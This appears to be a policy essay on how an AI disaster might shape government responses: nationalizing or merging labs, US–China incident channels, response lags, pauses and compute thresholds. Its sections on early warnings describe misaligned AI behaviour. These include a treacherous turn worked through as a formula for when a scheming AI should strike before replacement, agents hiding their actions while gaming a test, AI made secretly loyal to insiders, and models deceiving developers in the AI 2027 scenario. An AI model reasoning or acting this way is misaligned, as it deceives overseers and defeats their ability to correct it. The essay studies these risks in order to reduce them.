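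The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said in New York the week before that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. In the same speech, he said he expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

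The incident channel may be the most useful of these agreements after a disaster, because it could stop a false accusation before it spread. If American officials had called Beijing within an hour of the imagined attack on the Chinese grid, named the lab responsible and offered its logs, Chinese leaders would at least have had an explanation other than an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct line only after the Cuban missile crisis, so it is encouraging that this channel comes before any comparable AI scare.

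But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials also can't pass on what a lab hasn't told them, and Australia's long wait to hear about the Medicare breach suggests this could be a common problem.

Even an imperfect channel could be worth having. Suppose it lowered the chance of racing and state takeover in the worked example from 25 to 20 percent and raised the chance of misdirected rules by the same five percentage points. Existential risk after a disaster would fall from 9.75 to 9.55 percent, without either country giving up any chips or models.

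## Would a disaster lead governments to take over or merge the AI labs, and would that be safer?

The worked example counted racing and state takeover as one outcome, because fear of a foreign rival can cause both. But a government that controlled the labs could either speed them up or make them stop, so a takeover might not have the same effect as a race.

### Five kinds of takeover

Nationalization means the state takes ownership or effective command of frontier AI companies. Consolidation means merging frontier work into fewer projects, whoever owns them. A US government that wanted either could choose from at least five arrangements.

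| Arrangement | What the government gets | What US law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Whole companies | An act of Congress and a fair price |
| Equity stake | Shares, votes and perhaps board seats | The company's consent or an act of Congress |
| Emergency command | Priority for its orders, or control over who uses a model | Existing emergency or export powers, within limits |
| A licensed few | The right to refuse permission | Probably a new law |
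| One merged project | Most of the country's AI chips and researchers in one place | Money from Congress and a way around competition law |

Full ownership would be the hardest to arrange. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, even during the Korean War, because Congress had given him no such power. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, valued a half stake in the largest AI companies at about $7 trillion in June 2026. Buying all of them would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year.

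*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 report by the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that the US government will tighten its control in steps and buy companies outright only as a last resort. It lists 13 sets of measures, each running from mild to drastic. Control over management, for example, could start with government advisers, move to a joint committee of officials and executives, and end with the government choosing the executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

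Emergency powers are quicker. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first and direct scarce supplies to national defence. It originally let the government seize property too, but that power lapsed in 1953. jhallard observes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that governments have used the act mainly to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during COVID-19. The act would therefore work better on a data centre than on a research team, whose members can resign.

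It is unsettled how far the Defense Production Act applies to AI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether this was legal depended on exactly what the government was demanding.

A licensing system would leave the labs privately owned but let officials decide who may build or release frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a robust version would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers could cover part of it. Very strict licensing might also lead companies to sue for compensation, arguing that the rules had destroyed their business.

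### Why a disaster makes a takeover likelier

A dangerous model is mainly its developer's problem until a disaster kills people. Voters will then ask why the president left the model in private hands, and taking control of the labs would be a very visible response. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the choice in both countries will depend on leaps in AI development and on how leaders perceive the risk. A disaster could change that perception very quickly.

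The kind of disaster would matter too. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that once AI masters cyberwarfare, governments will face intense pressure to step in and will treat AI companies much as they treat uranium miners, without fully nationalizing them. The same pressure would weaken the case for a pause, since no government would want to fall behind another country's automated hackers.

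Past takeovers suggest two further reasons why a government might act. The first is that it no longer trusts private companies with security. Before the September 11 attacks, US airlines hired contractors to screen passengers. In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, and within a year federal employees had taken over screening at nearly every commercial airport. But federal rules had allowed passengers to carry knives with blades under four inches, so replacing the screeners didn't by itself fix the weakness the hijackers had used. The new screeners weren't always better, either. According to a report leaked in 2015, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 tests.

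The second reason is that the company can't pay. After the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) faced enormous bills for compensation and cleanup. In July 2012 a state-backed fund put in 1 trillion yen and took just over half of the voting rights, mainly so that TEPCO could keep paying victims and supplying electricity. An AI lab that had to pay for thousands of deaths might also face bankruptcy, and the government could hardly let a bankruptcy court auction the lab's models.

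Neither case shows that governments normally respond to a disaster with a takeover. The United States did not nationalize the owner of Three Mile Island, or BP after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. An AI disaster would be more likely to lead to a takeover if it both frightened the security agencies and ruined the company.

### When the owner is also the inspector

The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb project in 1947, and in 1954 Congress gave it the conflicting jobs of promoting private nuclear power and making sure that the reactors were safe. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own experts had serious doubts about the emergency cooling systems it was defending. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for reactor safety to a separate regulator.

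Japan made a similar mistake and corrected it after Fukushima. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so in 2012 the government set up an independent regulator. In 2021 that regulator effectively barred TEPCO from restarting its largest plant because of security failures. In one of them, an employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. TEPCO was under state control by then, which had not prevented these failures, but a separate regulator could still block the restart.

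The American government already has a strong interest in both using AI and making it safe. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a June directive called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. If the same officials ran a national AI project, they would have to decide whether to delay a model that their own agencies were waiting for.

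### The order against Fable and Mythos

The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that the government can take control of AI models without a disaster. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, and only selected customers could use Mythos 5. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

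The Commerce Department's order came that evening. It barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from using the models, even inside the United States. The order did not itself shut the models down, but Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic and the White House disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks replied that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) suggests the order was retaliation for Anthropic's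 earlier refusal to let the government use its models for mass surveillance and robot weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the government's letter gave no details of the threat.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return for an easing of the standoff, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called this a "de-facto licensing regime". So the White House got part of a licensing system without a new law, which a full system would need.

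The order limited who could use two finished models but did not stop anyone from training the next ones. That made it much smaller than the pause safety experts had been calling for, though Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wondered whether it was that pause. Amodei's proposal that month would also let the government block unsafe models, but Anthropic wants the process to be fair, transparent and set out in law. OpenAI's proposal is weaker because its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

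### Who wants the state in charge?

Most of the 2026 debate about public ownership began before the July breach, and much of it was about money. On 18 June, Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would use the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders's office quotes him saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

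The commission could vote against a dangerous project. But the public would have some of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, because the fund would also pay every American more than $1,000 a year at first. A government that wanted to halt AI development would have to explain why those payments were shrinking.

President Trump was also open to a public stake in the companies, though by agreement with them. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him calling it "a partnership in this revolution". *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund under one proposal, and that Anthropic did not take part.

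Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials who owned part of an AI company would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. If government control slowed innovation, it could lower existential risk by giving safety researchers more time, or raise it by leaving them with fewer methods to try.

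The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) made the opposite case on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says a few untrustworthy oligarchs control it. He cites an Anthropic researcher who gives AI a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, and complains that outsiders cannot know whether such warnings are sincere. That is a good reason for inspections but a weaker one for public ownership, since governments also keep secrets about their weapons.

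### What a merger would do to the risk

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, is the most careful treatment of merging the labs. It concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

A merger should make it harder to steal a model. Suppose five labs each have a 10 percent chance of losing a frontier model to thieves in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

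$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

A single project with the same defences would have a 10 percent chance of theft, and it could probably afford better defences. But spies would try harder and sooner to steal from it, because everything worth stealing would be in one place. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep models from terrorists than from China. The government could also require strong security at several labs without merging them.

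Merging the American labs would stop them from cutting corners to beat each other, and fewer separate projects would mean fewer chances for one of them to lose control of an AI system. However, rival labs also check each other's claims, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors. A merger would remove both benefits, and regulation might reduce the racing without a merger.

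A merged project would be easier to pause because no American competitor could overtake it. Pooling chips might also give it a longer lead over China, and it could use some of that lead for safety work at the most dangerous point. But if politicians had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they would find it hard to tell voters that the project was stopping. Bureaucracy might also slow the project until the lead was gone.

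Outside scrutiny would probably decrease. After the July breach, independent researchers examined the agents' behaviour, California served a subpoena, and a nonprofit sued. Had a secret federal project caused the breach, officials could have classified the evidence, and the government's legal immunities would have blocked much of what the state and the nonprofit did. An employee who gave the story to a newspaper might have gone to prison. There would also be fewer experts outside the project able to recognise a problem.

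A single project might also settle on one approach to safety. If several labs use different methods to train and monitor their models, the others can learn from a failure at one. This advantage is smaller while the leading labs use similar methods. A merged project could run several teams with different approaches, but it would have to keep funding teams that disagreed with its leaders.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project could keep its best models to itself, because no competitor would force it to sell access. A few insiders could also train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, with fewer outsiders able to notice. If those systems later ran the army or the civil service, the insiders could seize power and perhaps never lose it. This danger does not depend on misalignment, and would be greater if the systems reliably did what the insiders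 wanted. Courts and oversight boards could reduce the danger, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

Finally, China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. The saviour premium in Tan's model would apply here too, since each government would have even less reason to trust the other's project.

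Barnett and Scher see similar trade-offs. They rate a US national project as low risk for misuse but high risk for loss of control, war and a harmful permanent order. They rate the present light-touch approach as high risk for misuse and loss of control, and medium risk for the other two.

The two groups disagree most about how likely misalignment is to end in catastrophe. Forethought puts the chance below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone who thought catastrophe much more likely might accept a greater risk of dictatorship if a merger would provide a real ability to pause.

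### The merger in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how a merger could reduce one danger and increase another. A fictional American lab, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model is deceiving it. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and the frightened government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the lab. Nobody has died at this point, so the government is responding to a warning rather than a disaster.

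The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who help prove that the model has been lying. OpenBrain shuts the model down and loses its lead over China. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent.

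A narrow vote decides on the slowdown, and the merger makes it feasible. The legal route looks doubtful because the act gives the president no clear power to close a company, but the competitors' leaders agree to support the plan in return for concessions, and nobody challenges it in court.

The drawback is that a committee of at most 20 people, including the president, controls the most powerful technology in the world. Some members are tempted to seize power. They hold back partly because they don't trust their allies, and partly because outsiders can read the models' reasoning and would notice if the models were secretly loyal to someone. In *AI 2027* the committee uses its power mostly well, which is the most fortunate part of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not recommending this path.

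A 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, which is closer to the actual industry. With rivals that close, a lab that stopped alone would lose its lead within weeks. A merger would then do more to make a pause possible, and so would a law that stopped all three labs at once.

### When would consolidation lower the risk?

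The table divides the 10 percent baseline among four dangers. It compares a merged project that is open to independent inspectors and willing to pause with a secret one meant to beat China. The figures are guesses, in percentage points of existential risk.

| Danger | No merger | Inspected project | Secret project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Misuse, including of stolen models | 2 | 1 | 1 |
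| War between great powers | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 8.7 | 13.2 |

Even the inspected project makes war and dictatorship more likely. If it didn't reduce the risk of loss of control, the total risk would be 10.5 percent, so it has to cut the risk of loss of control by at least a twelfth to be worthwhile. Forethought doubts that centralising would cut it significantly, which partly explains its verdict.

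The result also affects the worked example. If 10 of the 25 percentage points for racing and state takeover were for an inspected project, with a multiplier of 0.87 instead of 1.4, existential risk after a disaster would be about 9.2 percent rather than 9.75 percent.

A merger could plausibly achieve this if it gave someone the power and a reason to stop. The project would need a comfortable lead over China or an agreement with it, and a regulator independent of the people running the project. Employees would need a protected way to report problems to Congress. No small group should be able to change the models' instructions in secret, and companies outside the project should be able to use models nearly as good as its best. If the government instead merged the labs by emergency order, classified their work and told them to hurry, the result would probably resemble the last column more closely.

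A government frightened by a disaster is more likely to take control of the AI labs in secret and without a separate regulator. It can use emergency powers at once, while a regulator takes time to set up, and it can easily defend secrecy when people are looking for an enemy.

Licensing a few labs could provide some of the same benefits with less danger. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. The government could then stop every American lab at once, but the labs would remain rivals that watch each other and compete for customers. Congress would have to pass the law, and the regulator would need enough expertise to refuse a company that insisted its next model was safe.

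## Does it matter how capable AI is when the disaster comes?

Congress would need months to pass a licensing law, and the labs would keep building more capable models while it debated. So how much any response can help depends partly on how capable AI already is when the disaster happens.

### Early, late and in between

Suppose an AI agent turns against its developer and kills people while such agents are still weak. The agent spreads clumsily and brings down a hospital network, and engineers stop it within a day. Governments have time to act, and little of the economy depends on AI. But people can easily dismiss the deaths as the result of a bug. Many people explained the Hugging Face breach in much the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions,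 while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents improved. Someone who accepts only the security explanation will ask only for better-sealed tests.

If the same disaster happens when AI is more capable, the evidence of danger is much stronger. Investigators might find that the agent had planned the attack for months, and few people would still call it a bug. But by then AI systems may do most of the research at the labs, so withdrawing one model would not stop work on the next. Power companies and armies may no longer employ people who can do the work without AI. A general shutdown would cause a second disaster, and the government might have to rely on an AI system to estimate the damage before ordering one.

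Between these two periods there may be a useful window, when an agent can do something that even sceptics recognise as deliberate, but people still do enough of the research and other work that they could stop. The window could be short. If AI took over most AI research within a few months, much of the window could pass in the ten weeks that the Senate took to hold its hearing on the Hugging Face breach.

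There may be no period when AI is capable enough to do something unmistakably alarming but still too weak to be an existential threat. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that danger doesn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon.

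Kapoor and Narayanan expect more continuity, and think the incidents of 2026 support this view. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small. But they also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. If abilities can grow that fast in one field, the window could be shorter than the general pace of progress suggests.

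### Will the response arrive in time?

For a disaster to lead to restraint that works, the restraint has to take effect while people can still regain control:

$$t_{\text{disaster}} + \text{response lag} < t_{\text{no return}}$$

Here $t_{\text{no return}}$ is the point after which nobody could regain control of AI. We don't know when that is, or whether it will ever come, but we can use forecasts of automated AI research to make a cautious guess. In September 2026 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research estimated that automated AI researchers could arrive within two years. Lermen (2026) cites similar forecasts from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gives a 60 percent chance that AI research will need no humans by the end of that year. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thought a model might train its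 own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though perhaps only a model well behind the frontier.

Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when people expect fast progress. Loss of control could also come years after research is automated, or never. But control would probably be harder to regain once AI systems could improve themselves without people, so the end of September 2028 can serve as the deadline.

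The response lag is the time between a disaster and the response to it. The American drug law passed 11 months after the thalidomide disaster. If an AI law took as long, and officials then had 90 days to write the rules, as they would under the AI Kill Switch Act, the lag would be about 14 months. With a law passed as fast as the Patriot Act and the same 90 days for rules, it would be about four and a half months. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models took about a day because it used an existing power. Balleisen found that rules after a crisis often take a decade or more. The table shows the latest date a disaster could happen and still lead to each kind of response in time, both for the original deadline and for one three years later.

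| Response | Lag | Latest disaster, 2028 deadline | Latest disaster, 2031 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | About a day | End of September 2028 | End of September 2031 |
| Law as fast as the Patriot Act | 4.5 months | Mid-May 2028 | Mid-May 2031 |
| Law as fast as the thalidomide law | 14 months | End of July 2027 | End of July 2030 |
| Typical reform after a crisis | 10 years | September 2018 | September 2021 |

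If the deadline is 2028, even a response as quick as the one to thalidomide would come in time only if the disaster happened within the next eight months. The typical reform would come too late for either deadline. Emergency orders are fast enough, but the June order did nothing to stop the training of new models.

The real deadline is uncertain, so a longer lag lowers the chance of success gradually. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to fall in any month of the four years from October 2028, and a disaster happens just before that period begins. A 14-month lag would leave 34 of the 48 months, so restraint would arrive in time with a probability of 71 percent. If restraint halves existential risk when it is in time and does nothing when it is late, its average multiplier is

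$$0.71 \times 0.5 + 0.29 \times 1.0 \approx 0.65$$

In the worked example, a multiplier above 0.6 made the disaster a risk factor, and with 0.65 the risk after a disaster is about 10.1 percent. The multiplier stays at or below 0.6 only if restraint comes in time in at least 80 percent of cases. On these assumptions, that requires a lag of less than ten months, which is shorter than the lag before the thalidomide law.

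The lag also includes the time it takes people to learn what caused the disaster. Australia took about three months to learn of the Medicare breach. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier meant to catch chemical and biological misuse had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed. If investigators took that long to find out that AI had helped cause an epidemic, the 14-month lag would become 25 months.

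### Would a dangerous system reveal itself early?

An older argument implies that a disaster caused by misalignment could never come early enough for people to act on the warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky has long made a similar case. Suppose an AI system wants something its developers would not allow, and understands that they can retrain it or switch it off. If it misbehaves while it is weak, they will do so, and it won't get what it wants. It does better to cooperate until it is strong enough to win. A weak system with dangerous aims would then behave just like a safe one, and its first openly hostile act would come when people could no longer stop it.

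Bostrom added that experience could make people more confident at just the wrong time. For years, smarter systems would cause fewer accidents. Developers would reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer and give them more freedom, until one was so capable that its intelligence made it more dangerous.

But developers now replace their models every few months, which changes the calculation for a system that is waiting. Let $p$ be its chance of success if it acts now, $q$ its chance if it survives until later, and $r$ the probability that its developer replaces it first. If a failed attempt costs the system nothing except its chance to try later, it does better by acting now when

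$$p > (1-r)\,q$$

Suppose an AI would have a 5 percent chance of taking over if it tried now, and a 60 percent chance if it tried later and had not been replaced by then. If the probability of replacement is 50 percent, waiting gives it a 30 percent chance, so it waits. If the probability of replacement is 95 percent, waiting gives it only a 3 percent chance, so it does better by acting now, even though it will fail 19 times out of 20. Each failure that people noticed would give them a warning.

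This reply is weaker if the system expects its successors to want the same things. If it thinks half of them would, and would have the same 60 percent chance, then waiting is worth

$$0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 0.32$$

even with a 95 percent probability of replacement. A system that helps to train the next model might also be able to pass on its aims deliberately. Automating AI research would therefore give a misaligned system a new reason to wait, at the same time as it shortened the window in which a warning could help.

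Uneven abilities are another reason to expect early failures. A model can be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at predicting how people will react, so it may overestimate its chances of taking over a company's computers by failing to account for an engineer who can unplug them. Even if most systems estimated their chances well, the first attempt would probably come from one that had badly overestimated its chances.

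On the other hand, good safeguards could prevent these helpful failures. If a developer blocks the clumsy attempts before they do any harm, the first attempt to succeed may come from a much more capable system. Blocking an attack is still better than letting it kill people, but if the developer doesn't disclose it, other people won't get the warning they need.

The Hugging Face breach only partly supports the replies to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The agents misbehaved openly enough for people to catch them, although some tried to hide what they were doing. But their goal was to do well on a test, which gave them no reason to wait for years, so the breach provides little evidence about a system whose aims would require it to take power. Records of incidents also include only the agents that people caught, so they would omit any patient system that hid its aims successfully.

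The argument applies only to systems that plan to avoid correction. Even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are completely right, misuse by a terrorist or an accident with a faulty targeting system could cause a mid-sized disaster before AI becomes superintelligent. But people would learn less from such a disaster about losing control of AI.

### How much time is left for an early warning?

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had reported in August 2026 that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

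That matters for timing because limited capabilities are the one protection that every new model weakens. A lab that relied on safeguards could hope to improve those safeguards as its models improved. But if the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm without people noticing, they will stop being safe once they can.

No one can count on seeing that moment arrive, either. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, but better access would not necessarily have reassured them more. The report also lists as a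 limitation that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic's own ratings of the risk from its models have risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later the rating was "low". These categories are too loose for us to predict from the trend when the rating will become "high". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, partly because labs may simply have trained their models to do well on alignment tests.

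How much time is left also depends on how much AI contributes to AI research, and METR's findings suggest the early period may already be ending. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite Dario Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

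How much of that acceleration comes from AI is disputed. METR attributed 80 percent of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have expanded the computing power it uses for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the author still updates, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, the acceleration came from a single improvement, not from AI starting to speed up its own development.

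It's hard to choose between these explanations, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There is also a sign of acceleration at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that since February 2026, OpenAI's new models' errors in predicting the company's own code had been falling about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. Better prediction doesn't translate directly into dangerous abilities, but it would be unwise to assume that the useful window will last for several years. A government that wants to be able to use it should try to shorten the response lag now.

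### What would a pause achieve?

Suppose a disaster comes in time and governments agree on a pause. A common objection is that the pause would only delay progress. Factories would keep making AI chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and developers could use both to make a sudden leap when the pause ended.

The ideas could matter more than the chips. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that developers can reach the same ability with a sixth of the computing power. If the supply of chips also doubled each year, then after a two-year pause the resources available for training would have grown in effect by a factor of

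$$2^2 \times 6^2 = 144$$

They would have grown just as much over the same two years without a pause. The pause would remove the intermediate models, in which developers could have noticed a problem while it was still small, but it would not make the eventual model more capable.

The size of the leap depends on what the pause covers, though. The factor of 144 assumes that research continues at full speed, but researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

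$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing})^{0.45}$$

If a pause cut research computing to a tenth and left the number of researchers unchanged, progress would continue at about 35 percent of its previous rate. Two years of new ideas would then improve efficiency about 3.6-fold instead of 36-fold, and the leap when the pause ended would be about 14-fold. The leap would be even smaller if investors stopped paying for chips that nobody could use.

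Some ideas for improving AI also can't be tested properly during a pause. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small experiments and much more in large ones. In one invented example, an improvement raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A ban on large runs would keep researchers from learning how valuable such ideas are. But it could also make the end of a pause more dangerous, since an idea that had seemed almost useless might prove very powerful in the first large run.

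Ending the pause gradually would avoid much of this danger. Governments could raise the limits in small steps, and continue only if the latest models passed their safety tests. Axios' *First look* describes a similar plan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The United States and China would verify each other's slowdown, labs would publish almost everything except the models themselves, and superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. The plan would give safety researchers a series of slightly more capable models to study, but governments would have to keep to the schedule for more than a decade.

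The timing of the disaster affects how well a pause would work. If it starts early, people still do most of the research, so limits on computing slow it down a lot. The drawback is that safety researchers would spend the time on weak models, which may not have the faults that matter most. Now suppose the pause starts late, when AI systems have increased research labour a hundredfold. Using the same formula, with research computing again cut to a tenth, progress would still be about

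$$100^{0.55} \times 0.1^{0.45} \approx 4.5$$

times as fast as it was when people did the work. (This assumes that the AI researchers themselves run on chips the pause doesn't cover.) A ban on large training runs might therefore work well in 2027 and do little a few years later, unless it also covered the computers on which AI systems do research.

Officials would also have to find the forbidden training runs, which is getting harder. A common proposal is to regulate models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. His Anthropic colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging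 Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

That tenfold reduction may not help for long. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

or about 15 months. If Congress adopted the lower threshold after a disaster and took 14 months to put it into effect, developers would already have used up most of the reduction.

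backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips, since a smaller group that nobody monitors might soon be enough to build a dangerous model. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had made the claim only about "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Kaplan also describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a lab needs far more of it for all its experiments together than for one training run. A limit on a lab's total computing would therefore probably keep working for longer than a limit on each model, and Tadepalli's analysis favours rules of that kind.

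## Which features of the incident would decide the outcome?

A limit on computing power needs political support, and some disasters would create far more support than others. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a group of researchers listed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know about AI | Criminals use AI agents to attack a utility |
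| Timely | People can still act afterwards | An agent escapes while engineers can still stop it |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Drivers can't buy petrol |
| Sudden | The harm arrives, or becomes obvious, in a short time | A city loses its water overnight |
| Unexpected | People did not already believe it would happen | An agent lies to the engineers trying to stop it |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, even if they are wrong | Police publish an attacker's chatbot logs |
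| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Voters demand limits instead of AI defences |
| Ready response | A workable policy already has advocates | Congress has a bill it can pass |

The researchers graded possible disasters on the first seven criteria. They left out the last because it depends mostly on preparation and very little on the disaster.

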